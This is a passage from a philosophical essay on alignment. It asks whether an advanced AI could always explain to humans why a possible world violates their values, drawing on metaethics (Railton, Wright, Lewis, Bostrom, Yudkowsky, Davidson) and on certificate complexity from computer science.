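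Peter Railton proposed a similar connection for what is good for a person. In a much-quoted 1986 passage, which Fanciullo examines in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Railton says that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must be connected with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if he were rational and aware. Railton calls the idea that it might fail to engage him in any such way "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In Fanciullo's example, Ann finds her job tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative, and her religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these things are good for her anyway. By the same reasoning, W cannot be bad for us merely because it lacks something that we would not find at all compelling or attractive even if we understood it perfectly.

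Fanciullo objects to a common way of making this precise, which is that a thing is good for someone only if she values it. Babies, cats and dogs seem unable to value anything in the relevant sense, but health is surely good for them. He also imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating, dancing and reading but doesn't value enjoyment. Her life still seems better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. He suggests the weaker requirement that a person must have some positive feeling in connection with whatever is good for her.

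This version gives much weaker support to the summarisability thesis. Warmth engages a baby, but nobody can explain to a baby why a cold house is bad. Similarly, W might lack something that would delight us if we had it, but that A could not describe to us beforehand. Railton also sets a demanding standard for the person whom the good must engage. In a passage that Loeb (1995) quotes, he says that a person's good is what that person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in his thinking. Railton (2003) leaves aside moral and aesthetic value in *Facts and values*, so his requirement does not cover a world that is terrible only because it is unjust.

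Crispin Wright's account of moral truth would cover injustice. He treats a true moral statement as one that is "superassertible", meaning that somebody could have grounds for it that would survive any further checking and any improvement in their information. On this view, no moral truth is impossible to recognise. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, notes that modern anti-realists about ethics have typically denied that moral statements are true. Superassertibility would let them accept that some are. Harth (2020), in *Irresolvable Disagreement, Objectivist Antirealism and Logical Revision*, finds this promising because it preserves the objectivity of morality without requiring an explanation of how people gain access to an independent moral reality.

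The idea is easiest to accept for a subject like humour. It makes little sense to call a joke hilarious if nobody could ever find it funny. Wright (2012), in *Replies*, mentions humour and colour as subjects where there may be special grounds for denying that a claim can be true when even all the evidence available in principle would not show it. If badness is like funniness in this respect, a world that nobody could ever recognise as bad is not bad.

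Philosophers dispute whether ethics is such a subject. *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (Wright 1994) reports Timothy Williamson's objection that superassertibility can serve as truth only in the most limited areas of discourse. Disagreement causes a further problem. Suppose two people know everything relevant about W and still disagree about whether it is terrible, and nothing could settle the matter. Then neither "W is terrible" nor its denial has grounds that would survive all further checking, so neither is true, but classical logic requires one of them to be true.

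None of these theories limits how long recognition may take. A civilisation might need 10,000 years to assemble the evidence that W is terrible, and Wright's condition would still be met. The theories do support the idea that a value is not ours if no amount of deliberation or information could lead us to it. If there is a path from us to the value, A can give a provenance account, which says that the path exists and describes how it begins. The reductio may be able to establish only that A can give this kind of account.

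### Steiner's open-question argument

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner uses Moore's open-question argument to make another argument against unexplainable hellworlds. Moore observed that, for any proposed definition of goodness, people can still sensibly ask whether the things that meet it are good. If goodness is defined as pleasure, for instance, one can ask whether a pleasant life is always a good one. Moore concluded that goodness cannot be defined in such terms.

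Steiner applies the open-question argument to the most generous standard available, which is all of human judgement, cleverness and reflection. A world passes if it looks fine at first, after people have examined it closely and thought about it abstractly, and after they have built tools to inspect it further. If the question "But is it good?" is still open at that point, the answer could be no. In Steiner's usage, an indescribable hellworld is a world where the answer is no. He thinks this takes the open-question argument to the point of absurdity, since it is unclear what could make a world bad after it has passed every test people could devise.

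A moral realist will not find this absurd. Others can accept that the question remains open without accepting that the hellworld is possible, because a question can make sense even when only one answer is possible. Someone who knew no chemistry could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, although nothing else could have been water. So Steiner may be right that there are no such hellworlds, even if people could still wonder whether they had found one.

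Steiner's hellworld also differs from Armstrong's in that every tool reports it is fine. In Armstrong's, A knows that W is terrible but may be unable to say why. If A counts as one of the tools, W fails Steiner's inspection as soon as A reports that it is terrible. Steiner's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that there could be badness no person or tool can detect, though it does not rule out a world that A can detect as bad but cannot explain.

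Steiner also argues that doubt about whether a world is bad limits how bad it can be. He compares this to hard choices, which tend to matter less, and says that a preference that cannot influence his choices is weak. Hard choices do tend to matter less when they are hard because the options are about equally good. But a choice can also be hard because the chooser lacks information. Someone choosing between two unlabelled bottles, one of medicine and one of poison, faces a hard choice that matters enormously. The preference could also influence choices through A's verdict, since a person who trusts A can reject W without knowing which of her values it violates.

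One reader compared ethics with physics, and Steiner replied that the two are very different. People who are wrong about physics are wrong about something outside themselves, which may stay hidden from them and can easily be too complicated for a human mind. But people change their minds about ethics because they are human and grow as they live, not because they are discovering objective truths. He thought it would be senseless to suggest that the true ethics might be too complicated for a human mind to contain.

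Even if Steiner is right about ethics, a violation involves a world as well as a value. W is a physical object, and its workings can be as complicated as any physics. A person could have a simple value, such as wanting people to be free, and be unable to follow how W's institutions deprive them of freedom. A could then name the value and leave out the mechanism. Steiner's contrast makes a partial account more likely, but it does not make a complete one possible. The contrast is weaker for values that people do not yet hold, because human inventions can have consequences that nobody has worked out, as the rules of chess do.

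Steiner concedes that there is no single standard for what counts as explainable. A world could satisfy one standard and fail another, and he thinks such a conflict can look like indescribable badness. Suppose a listener sees nothing wrong with W after a ten-minute summary, but is appalled after spending a month in a simulation of it. W's badness is explainable if the simulation counts as an explanation, but may not be if only statements count. Armstrong's thesis is about statements, so even if A could not always say what was wrong with a hellworld, Steiner could still be right that every hellworld would eventually make sense to us. Steiner reaches a similar conclusion about heavenworlds, the opposite of hellworlds.

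### Whether people can care about what they cannot comprehend

In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home (2025) claims that, by default, humans care only about things they could in principle easily comprehend or influence. Q Home reasons that people could not have come to value anything that was too hard for them to comprehend or influence in the past, and that new values grow out of similar older ones. For example, people care about diamonds, but not about the individual photons that bounce off them or the quantum entanglements between their atoms.

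Many things people care about seem incomprehensible, but Q Home argues that people's preferences are really about comprehensible properties of those things. Q Home compares this to a computer program that produces an unpredictable stream of numbers. It would be strange to care which number comes next, but natural to want the program to keep existing. In another example, a doctor tells a patient who knows nothing about the body that something incomprehensible could kill him, and that preventing this requires changing something else incomprehensible. The patient still understands everything that matters to his values.

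If the principle is true, it is enough to support Armstrong's claim for the values people hold today. Every violation would affect some property people can understand, so A could name that property and leave the rest unexplained, as the doctor does. It could say, "A process you could never follow destroys whatever in this world corresponds most closely to a person." This is a short object-level account, although the listener would learn almost nothing about the process.

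The commenter TsviBT objected that human values are provisional and concern things that people are not supposed to comprehend fully. TsviBT's example was friendship, which matters partly because a friend is another mind who can always surprise you. Q Home answered that friendship works like the number program, because we can want a friend to go on being whoever she is without understanding her completely. TsviBT replied that such preferences are only how people put their values into practice over short periods. If so, what people value could come to extend beyond the properties they can comprehend now.

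Davidmanheim, another commenter, gave the example of delicious food, which people sought out and improved for thousands of years without understanding its chemistry or how the brain responds to it. Q Home replied that wanting a certain taste is different from wanting the particular chemicals that produce it, and much simpler. But Davidmanheim pointed out that people can judge the foods they have tried without knowing much about those they haven't, and that extrapolating from familiar cases becomes less reliable the further they go. A hellworld may be very far from anything familiar. If people's reaction to it depended on brain processes that nobody could summarise, A could still tell them that they would find life there revolting, but might be unable to say what they would be reacting to.

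Steiner also commented on this post, objecting that it relies on a single scale of complexity shared by humans and AI. Something simple in the AI's terms might be complicated in ours. Q Home accepted that there are several scales but thought that humans and AI would share them all. If they don't, A might have a short description of what is wrong with W that becomes impractically long when A translates it for us.

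Another reader asked about people who improve their own minds and come to care about ever more complicated things. Q Home, the principle's author, replied that it only has to be true of current human values, because its purpose is to help define a safe AI that carries out particular tasks. Extrapolated values, the ones people would hold if they knew more and reasoned better, may include the complicated values that the principle leaves out.

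## Values that come from us but that we might not recognise

Armstrong's reductio starts from the point that our values derive from us. But facts about a person can determine things she has no way of finding out. Some people inherit malignant hyperthermia, a condition in which common anaesthetic gases cause a dangerous and often fatal fever. A fourteenth-century peasant could have had it. It would already have been true that those gases were likely to kill her, though nobody around her had the concepts to say so. If values work like this, facts about us could make W terrible without giving us any way to understand why.

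The example also helps Armstrong a little, because a time traveller could have told the peasant, "There is a vapour that puts people to sleep, and it would give you a fever that could kill you," and she would have understood the part that mattered. A counterexample to the summarisability thesis must be a value that really is ours, but about which even a well-informed and willing speaker can tell us almost nothing. Williams's theory of reasons and Wright's account of truth rule out values that no deliberation or evidence could reach, but not values that would take a great deal of either to reach.

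### Wanting to want

The philosopher David Lewis published a theory in 1989 that shows how our values could go beyond what we understand. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) holds that something is a value exactly when people like us would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which someone imagines the thing fully enough to respond to it.

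On Lewis's theory, value depends on our psychology, but we can still be wrong about what we would want to want under ideal conditions, because we have never been in those conditions and may be unable to get into them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this theory to defend transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) argues for exploring the ways of life open to "posthumans", beings with vastly greater capacities than people have. Bostrom argues that this need not mean giving up our values for theirs, because some of their values may already be ours. On Lewis's definition, a posthuman way of life is a value for us now if we would want to want it once we were perfectly acquainted with it, even if we still lack the faculties that such acquaintance requires.

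How much A could tell us about such a value depends on what prevents us from understanding it. Bostrom says he need not suppose that posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence in our language could express. He attributes our difficulty to a lack of brainpower, comparing it to our inability to visualise a 200-dimensional hypersphere or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall.

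The hypersphere is an encouraging comparison. Nobody can picture one in 200 dimensions, but it is easy to define as the set of all points at a fixed distance from a centre. In an ordinary ball, the outermost 1 percent of the radius contains about 3 percent of the volume. In a 200-dimensional ball it contains about 87 percent, because the inner 99 percent of the radius contains only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, of the volume. Someone who follows this arithmetic learns something surprising, true and important about an object she cannot picture. If a posthuman value is like this, A can give at least the outline of an object-level account.

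Bostrom also compares us to chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy. This comparison is a much bigger problem for Armstrong, because nobody can give a chimpanzee even a provenance account. But humans have language that lets us define new words, draw comparisons and describe what someone would come to care about. A chimpanzee's failure to understand us is therefore weak evidence that A could tell us nothing.

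A listener might follow A's outline and feel nothing, in which case she would not have a recognised account. Amy Kind quotes Lewis's view that having an experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to learn what it is like. L. A. Paul has suggested that neither testimony nor imagination can teach people what some new kinds of experience are like, though Kind questions whether this is true of imagination. If Paul is right, the listener's indifference is poor evidence about her values, because she could not imagine what A was describing. If imagination can do more than Paul allows, A might help her construct the new experience from familiar ones.

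Lewis also made a claim much like Armstrong's reductio. In a passage quoted in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir, 2020), he says that people investigating values ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value, and that they are right to, because "no such possibility exists". He challenges anyone who disagrees to tell a detailed story in which some specific thing turns out to be a value that we are not disposed to value, or the reverse. He had no idea how to tell such a story himself.

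Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, though she thinks it might be a good replacement for that concept. She gives the example of someone who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean but doubts that this has great value. She also suggests that theology could supply the detailed story Lewis asked for.

Even if Lewis is right that our values can't differ from our dispositions, Armstrong also needs the claim that A can always tell us something useful about those dispositions. They could be as hard to describe as anything else in the brain.

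### Evils we lack the faculties to appreciate

Bostrom writes about goods, but the same reasoning applies to evils. On a negative version of Lewis's definition, something is a disvalue for us if perfect acquaintance with it would make us want to want it gone. W could then contain something terrible that humans cannot appreciate as terrible.

A woman who has been deaf from birth is about to buy a flat at the end of a runway. Next year, an operation will give her full hearing. The noise would not trouble her now, but how she would react to it later may already depend on what she is like. A friend could give her a provenance account by telling her that she will want to move once she can hear. The friend could also give an object-level account by saying, "The planes will do to you what a light flashing in your bedroom would do, every night." She will probably recognise this as a reason against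 the flat because she already values sleep, even though she has never heard a plane.

A would have more trouble if the value were also unfamiliar. Suppose the inhabitants of W have a sense that humans lack, and we would find the way they treat one another revolting if we had it too. Suppose also that they don't mind this treatment, since otherwise A could just report that they are suffering. A can tell us that the fault lies in how they treat one another, and that we would be revolted by it if we had the new sense. We would then know roughly where the fault is, but we wouldn't understand it. This is a provenance account with a fragment of an object-level one, and most people would see it only as a reason to be careful.

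W is less worrying if it merely lacks some posthuman good, because a world could lack all such goods and still be as good as the Earth is today. A judge who had lived as a posthuman might think of ordinary human life as most people think of life after severe brain damage, and might rate W and the Earth equally low. If that counted as a hellworld, A could easily explain the verdict by saying, "W has nothing worse than your own world does, but you could have something far better." So the threat to Armstrong's thesis comes mainly from evils we can't appreciate, rather than from goods that W lacks.

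### How far extrapolation can go

Lewis's ideal judges are much like us, except that they know what they are judging. The idealised people in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* know more, think faster, are more the people they wished they were, and have "grown up farther together". The proposal counts only wishes on which the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere. People who have grown up may care about things that no amount of knowledge would have made them care about before, so this procedure is more likely than Lewis's to produce values that we find incomprehensible.

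Under these conditions, A can say something about values at any distance on Yudkowsky's scale. Even if we could not understand a value now, A can describe the path that leads to it.

An extrapolation of people's values can convince nearly everyone who reaches each step and still end somewhere that almost nobody will accept. Suppose each step convinces 99 percent of the people who accepted the one before. After 500 steps, fewer than 1 percent of the original group are left. A could truthfully tell a listener that nearly everyone who reaches a step finds it convincing, and also that she would almost certainly drop out before the end. Whether the final value is hers depends on why people drop out. If they get tired or make mistakes, a procedure that corrects for mistakes should carry on without them, but if they disagree, it isn't clear that the procedure is still working out what they value.

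Yudkowsky distinguishes distance from "spread", his term for unpredictability in the extrapolation. A value can be at a great distance with very little spread if everyone's extrapolation leads to it, although nobody at the start could understand why. Spread can also be large at a short distance, for example if two careers open to someone would leave her with opposite views about ambition. A may be unable to explain the distant value, even though it is definite. In the career example, there may be no definite value to explain, but A can easily describe the choice that her values depend on.

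### Values as the output of a computation

In a series of essays from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a moral word like "right" refers to one very large, fixed computation that people's moral judgements draw on, and that nobody knows all of its outputs. On his view, if everybody took a pill that made them approve of murder, murder would still be wrong, because "wrong" would still refer to the computation we have in mind now. Lewis, by contrast, says his own theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but "it comes too close for comfort".

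Someone can understand a definition without knowing what follows from it. For example, the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9, which is odd. The definition of pi that children learn at school settles this, whether or not anyone has worked it out. But if someone asks why the digit is odd, nobody can offer much more than the calculation. If W's badness is like the oddness of that digit, A can do little more than run the computation and report the result. It could add that the result comes from the computation that defines our values, but this would be true of every violation, so we would learn no more from the provenance account than from the bare verdict.

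Moral verdicts may be less opaque than the digits of pi, because A can change a world's features one at a time and see what happens to the verdict, which it can't do with pi. If W stops being terrible once its inhabitants are no longer lonely, A has learned that loneliness matters and can say so. This test won't help if the verdict depends on thousands of features in combination, or if every small change to W alters it unpredictably. Nobody knows how many human values are like that. The familiar ones aren't, since people can usually say that they object to a world because of its cruelty or its boredom, but these are the values that people have already put into words.

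Whether a bare output is useful depends partly on why the listener asked. Svavarsdóttir distinguishes two reasons for asking whether something is valuable. Someone may simply want the correct answer, and an oracle could save her some trouble by announcing it. Or she may want to go through the thoughts and feelings that the question invites. The oracle would then be unwelcome, like a person who reveals the killer to someone just starting a thriller. Svavarsdóttir suggests that defenders of theories like Lewis's should understand the question in the second way.

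People deciding whether to create W need only the first reason. But if they also want to know what kind of world to build instead, they need what the oracle leaves out.

### A judge who has lived every life

All of these procedures rely on a better-informed version of us. In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel argued that there may be no single point of view from which anyone could be fully informed. To compare two lives fairly, a judge has to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences can prevent others. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. Somebody who has already lived in a modern city cannot find out what that life is like, because not knowing about the city is part of it. If he forgot the city for a while and then got his memories back, he would be judging the Amish life after losing that innocence, and the two sets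 of memories might affect each other.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. As Murphy (1999) reports it, she argued that the information people need to assess possible ways of life would transform them, so their new desires would have no authority over the people they were before.

If Sobel is right, a verdict that seems to have no explanation may actually be undefined. Suppose the ideal judge has to experience ten lives, one of them in W, and the judge's opinion depends on which of the 3,628,800 possible orders they come in. If W seems terrible after half of those orders and pleasant after the rest, the procedure gives no verdict on W until somebody chooses an order. A would be right not to call W a hellworld, and there would be no violation for it to explain.

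A could still explain that judges who have lived somewhere with privacy hate W, while those who come to W first are happy there. This provenance account is unusually helpful because the listener can tell that she is more like the first group. It also comes close to naming the violated value. If there were no pattern in the orders, A could only give the totals.

Other verdicts would be definite even without a perfect judge. A world of constant torture will presumably seem terrible in every order. Lewis, whom Nolan quotes, thought that values are so diverse and conflicting that "even God could not pursue some without betraying others". On that view, many worlds cannot be ranked against one another, but one world can still be worse than another by every value. Hellworlds are more likely to be among the definite cases because they are extremely bad, though this isn't guaranteed for worlds as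 strange as the ones Armstrong has in mind.

Rosati objects instead that even a definite verdict may not be ours. Imagine that A tells a woman, "If you spent three thousand years as a mind much larger than your own, you would think W an abomination." She might reply that this mind wouldn't be her, and that she doesn't have to share its disgust. If Rosati is right about such changes, the woman has a good case, and W may violate that mind's values without violating hers. W would then not be a hellworld by her values.

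Bostrom gives some reasons to resist this reply. He thinks a person can gain much intelligence, memory and emotional sensitivity without ceasing to exist, and that people survive gaining capacities more easily than losing them, as in brain damage. He accepts that some ways of being may be too different from ours for anyone to adopt and remain the same person. But even if a person survives the change, her later values may not have authority over her earlier self. A religious convert is the same person as before, and her earlier self had no obligation to accept her later beliefs.

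The account of where the value came from can't settle this dispute, but it shows the woman that there is one. If A gave only a verdict, she would not know whether A was speaking for her or for a distant successor. Once she knows that the value appears only after three thousand years, she can decide how much weight to give it, even if she never learns what the larger mind objects to.

### Truths beyond human concepts

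All of the cases so far leave open whether A could describe the fault given enough time. Some philosophers think there may be truths that people cannot express at all. *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Oxford University Press, 2017) contrasts our ignorance of such truths with ordinary ignorance. We'll never know whether the number of T. rex that ever lived was odd or even, but we can ask the question, whereas with deeper ignorance we cannot even ask. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, calls a truth ineffable for us if creatures like us cannot, even in principle, represent it in thought or language.

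Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality probably extends beyond anything humans could conceive of. Some people lack concepts that others have. A person blind from birth may not fully understand colour, and an adult with the mental capacities of a nine-year-old cannot learn the general theory of relativity. If everyone had that adult's capacities, the theory would still be true, although nobody could understand it. There could be beings who are to us as we are to nine-year-olds, and what they know would be true even if they didn't exist.

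Donald Davidson argued against a version of this idea in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He asked whether speakers could have concepts so different from ours that nobody could translate their language. He thought we cannot grasp what it would be for sentences in such a language to be true, because our understanding of truth in a language depends on being able to translate it. To interpret anyone, we also have to assume that they agree with us about a great many things. If we could find no agreement at all, we would have no reason to think they were speaking.

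Nagel's argument depends on the world being independent of us, so it applies more easily to the features of W than to the values W violates. W could contain something humans cannot conceive of. But if that thing violates a familiar value, A can name the value and say what the thing does: "It leaves people with no choices, much as slavery does, but you have no concept of how." This statement is about half of an object-level account, and many people would recognise it as a reason against W.

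His argument can still apply to our values indirectly, since what we would care about under ideal conditions is also a fact, and stating that fact might take concepts we lack. Children are a mild example. A nine-year-old does not understand what is wrong with a marriage in which neither partner has been honest for years, though she may be disposed to hate it as an adult. Her parents can tell her that it is like having a best friend who is only pretending. The comparison leaves out most of what an adult would object to, but it gives her part of an object-level account. A may be able to do the same for us if the alien value develops from a familiar one. Otherwise it would have to teach us new concepts first, if we can learn them.

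Davidson's argument about language can also be adapted to values. Suppose our extrapolated selves react against W, but the reaction has no connection with anything we care about now or at any stage in between. We would have as little reason to call this one of our values as to call an untranslatable noise a sentence. This partly fills a gap in Armstrong's reductio by explaining why an entirely incomprehensible violation might not be a violation of our values.

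Davidson's clearest argument, however, excludes only a language that nobody can translate at all, and a hellworld needs only one unfamiliar value among many familiar ones. Similarly, people can understand most of what a foreigner says and be baffled by a single word. A possible translation may also be very long. If A needed ten thousand years to translate the objection to W, Davidson's requirement would be satisfied, but the people listening would still not understand the objection. At most, the argument gives us grounds to expect some connection between the strange value and our own, which is what A needs for a provenance account.

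### One group's heaven and another's hell

A reader of Charlie Steiner's post against indescribable heavenworlds made a different objection. People can imagine others, as when they picture a conversation with a friend. Suppose that a tiny genetic difference affecting how one part of the brain handles serotonin leads people, after reflection, to opposite views on whether these imagined people matter morally. One group, S–, concludes that they do, and that human minds must be altered so that they can no longer create imagined people. The other group, S+, concludes that they don't and finds the alteration repugnant. If each group filled its own universe, each group's heaven would be a hell to the other.

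The objector disputed that human minds are similar enough to agree about such worlds. Small differences between people can produce large differences in what they value, and everyone alive today makes up only a tiny part of the range of possible human minds. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for dispositional theories of value. These theories hold that something is a value because of how we are disposed to respond to it, so they need to explain what follows when people are disposed to respond differently. Lewis's theory allows for such differences. Nolan notes that "we" might, in the limit, cover only the speaker, in which case the same world could be a hellworld for one person and a heavenworld for her neighbour.

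This is a serious problem if we want A to recommend one world to everybody. But it doesn't show that A couldn't explain what is wrong with either world, since the objector has already done so in a few sentences. If A tells members of S+ that nobody in the S– heaven can imagine what a dead parent would have said, they will recognise this as a reason against that heaven. Members of S– will be horrified to hear that people in the S+ heaven create and discard minds whenever they daydream. A can give all four kinds of account, provided that it says whose values it is talking about.

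A would find it harder to advise someone who had never thought about imagined people and didn't know which group she belonged to. A could name the exact gene and part of the brain that her eventual view comes from, but this provenance account would give her no reason to think that either side is right. It might even make her trust her future view less, since a small difference in serotonin seems a poor basis for judging a whole universe. She would learn more from the two descriptions of what daydreaming does or does not do.

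## When a violation has a short description

A city of ten million people has no short description, but "The water supply is poisonous" may be all that anyone needs to know before deciding not to move there. Armstrong's counting argument is about how long it takes to describe a world, which can be very different from how long it takes to describe what is wrong with it, the subject of the summarisability thesis.

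### Counting worlds and counting faults

Armstrong says only that the set of things anyone can describe to a human is finite. To estimate the limit, suppose a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day. Over 50 years, she would read about 2.2 billion words. At roughly 10 bits a word, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, that is about 22 billion bits.

Now suppose a world consists of a trillion independent yes-or-no features. There are 2 to the power of a trillion such worlds, but only about 2 to the power of 22 billion messages that she could finish reading. Even if she and A agreed on the best possible code beforehand, almost no world would have a message of its own. If A listed W's features in order, she could read only about 2 percent of them in her lifetime. A trillion features is also very few for a world, since a grain of salt contains far more atoms than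 that.

However, A can describe everything that is wrong with W without describing everything about W. Suppose 1,000 of the features are faulty. A needs 40 bits to say where each one is, because 2⁴⁰ is just over a trillion, so it could list all 1,000 in 40,000 bits, or about 4,000 words. The woman would read that in 16 minutes. In her lifetime, she could read a list of nearly 550 million faults, and a more efficient code would fit more. But if half of the trillion features were faulty, in no particular pattern, even the best code would need about a trillion bits. In this simple model, most worlds are indescribable even if A describes only their faults.

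The numbers don't apply to partial accounts, because one sentence can be true of many worlds. If one of the trillion features is whether anyone is being tortured, "Someone is being tortured there" is true of half of all the worlds. With forty such sentences, each describing a different grave fault, only about one world in a trillion would have none of those faults.

### Three rules for judging a world

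Whether A can always briefly explain why a world is bad depends on how the world's features determine whether it violates people's values. The easiest case is a world with a witness, a small set of facts that is enough to establish the violation. Dagon was asking for a witness when comparing a summary to a proof.

Computer scientists call such a set of facts a certificate. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2000) surveys functions that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. A certificate fixes some of the inputs so that the output stays the same whatever the others are, and its size is the number of inputs it fixes. If the inputs are the features of a world and the output is whether the world is bad, a certificate for "bad" is a strict witness. Someone who knows the rule and those few facts can tell that the world is bad without checking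 its other features.

Under a perfection rule, a world is bad unless every feature is right. A single failure is a strict witness that the world is bad, even if the world has a trillion features. Showing that a world is good is much harder, because it requires checking all trillion. Few people would condemn a whole world over a dropped ice cream, so the rule resembles human values only for faults grave enough to ruin a world by themselves.

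Under a majority rule, a world of 1,000,001 features is bad if more than half of them fail. A strict witness must include at least 500,001 failures. If a listener knew of only 500,000, the other 500,001 features might all be fine, in which case the world would not be bad. She needs just as many when 60 percent of the features have failed, or even all of them.

She needs far fewer if she can accept a tiny risk of error. Suppose 60 percent of the features have failed and she picks 1,000 at random. She should find about 600 failures, and she will reach the wrong conclusion only if she finds 500 or fewer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random sample is likely to differ from the average, the probability of that is at most e^(–2 × 1,000 × 0.1²), which is e^(–20), or about 2 in a billion.

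The sample size she needs depends on how far the world is from the borderline, and hardly at all on how big the world is. If only 51 percent of the features had failed, she would need a sample of about 100,000 to be equally confident. This supports Demski's suggestion that explanations might protect people only against sufficiently bad options, since a hellworld should be far past the borderline. But the sample has to be random, because if A chose the 1,000 features, it could easily find 1,000 failures in a world where 99 percent of the features were fine.

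Under an odd-number rule, a world is bad if the number of failures is odd. Someone who knows every feature except one still can't tell whether the world is bad, because the last feature could change the answer. A random sample doesn't help either. The only strict witness is a complete list of the features.

A strict witness has to include every feature that could reverse the verdict by itself, and under the odd-number rule every feature could. A few facts therefore can't prove that a world is bad, but A could tell people that changing any one feature would repair it. The rule also defeats the method of finding a fault by asking A for verdicts on mixtures of W and a good world, because the feature people end up blaming might depend on the order in which they test the features.

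### Accounts without witnesses

The odd-number rule is consistent with the summarisability thesis, because A can give a short and true object-level account: "You object to worlds with an odd number of failures, and this one has an odd number." The listener understands this claim, but she can't check it without counting every failure, so she has to trust A. In some cases, an interactive proof, in which she questions A, could convince her of a fact that has no short witness.

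Real accounts are often easy to state but hard to prove. For example, proving "Nobody in W is ever happy" would mean checking everyone's whole life. A witness gives the listener evidence that W is bad, whereas a partial account only has to include something true about how it is bad.

A violation could lack both a witness and an object-level account if the rule was too complicated to state, as most possible rules are. If someone tossed a coin for every possible world of a trillion features to decide whether it was good or bad, nobody could state the resulting rule in a lifetime. A strict witness against any particular bad world would almost certainly have to include all but eight or fewer of its features. If it left out nine, there would be 512 ways to fill them in, and the coin tosses would have to have made every one of those worlds bad. This is so unlikely that, even with a trillion features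 to choose from, there is almost certainly no set of nine that could be left out.

If human values were like this, A could report its verdict and say that the verdict came from coin tosses, but it could tell people nothing more about W. So the summarisability thesis depends on human values having more structure than a random rule.

### Complex values and simple violations

Human values are complicated. People care about many things, make exceptions, and disagree about the exceptions. But violations of these values need not be equally complicated. A country's tax law may run to thousands of pages, and "He never filed a return" is still a complete explanation of how someone broke it.

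A mathematical example from Buhrman and de Wolf, put in terms of worlds, has 1,000 people, each with 1,000 possible sources of happiness, which makes a million features in all. The world is bad if anyone has no source of happiness. Written as a polynomial, this rule has the highest possible degree, a common measure of complexity, because one term multiplies all million features together. But a witness against a bad world needs only 1,000 facts, all about the same person, and A can sum them up by saying, "Nothing in this woman's life makes her happy."

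Values can also depend heavily on context without making violations hard to explain. The survey describes an "address function", in which some inputs determine which of the others matters. If 20 features describe the context, they can select any one of 1,048,576 further features, whose value determines whether the world is good. Every feature matters in some context, but in any given world A needs to report only 21 of them, the 20 that describe the context and the one they select.

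The same is true of a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers. A tree 40 questions deep can have over a trillion endings. Nobody could read the whole tree, but the 40 answers that lead to any one verdict explain it.

If a rule has low sensitivity, every verdict has a fairly small certificate. A rule's sensitivity is the largest number of features in any one world that could each reverse the verdict alone. Buhrman and de Wolf listed as an open problem whether a related measure could be much larger than sensitivity. Cai and Langley (2020) state in *Lecture 3*, notes from a Rutgers University course, that sensitivity, this related measure and certificate size are all equivalent up to polynomial factors. Human values probably don't have low sensitivity, because a good world could go wrong in millions of separate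 ways. Bad worlds can still be easy to explain. Under the perfection rule, a bad world has a witness of size one, even though a flawless world is sensitive to every feature.

The complexity of a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether A can explain its verdicts. The odd-number rule takes one sentence to state but has no short witnesses. A moral code long enough to fill a library could still have a short witness for every violation.

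### Whether human values could work like the odd-number rule

Moral judgements can look a little like the odd-number rule, although human values as a whole don't work that way, since moving a pebble doesn't turn a wonderful world into a terrible one. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, begins with an example in which each new fact reverses a person's judgement. She hears that an action involved breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides that the action was right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her original judgement.

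The promise case only superficially resembles the odd-number rule, because some of its facts matter more than others. Someone told only that breaking the promise led to many more deaths than it prevented would probably have reached the final verdict at once. That fact is nearly a witness by itself, which no single fact can be under the odd-number rule.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against a form of moral particularism, the view that morality does not consist of general principles. On the version they attack, actions people correctly call "wrong" have nothing in common except being wrong, or at least nothing that anyone could describe in non-moral terms. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out their argument and defends the particularists against it. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and can then apply them to new cases. According to Jackson,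 Pettit and Smith, the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern that learners pick up. The pattern may be enormously complex, and it may be a list of alternatives. For example, games may share no single feature, but every game might have at least one of several features.

They also argue that moral words apply to things because of what those things are like. If wrong actions had nothing in common, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" to them so consistently.

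If this is right, human values can't be like the coin-tossing rule, which has no pattern that anyone could learn from examples. But the argument doesn't rule out the odd-number rule, which any child who can count could learn if she were shown complete worlds and told which were bad.

People learn values from small parts of the world, however. A girl sees her brother pull the cat's tail, and her father tells her that this is cruel. She has seen a few features of one scene and knows nothing about most of the universe. Under the odd-number rule, neither she nor her father could infer anything about the verdict from those features. If people can teach a value by pointing at scenes, the verdict must often stay the same whatever the rest of the world is like, so the value must often have witnesses, or something close to them. This is a better reason to expect short explanations than the existence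 of a pattern, but it applies most clearly to familiar values in familiar situations. Values that people would acquire only after a long extrapolation need not be teachable in this way, and some of them could behave like the odd-number rule.

### If nobody can state the pattern

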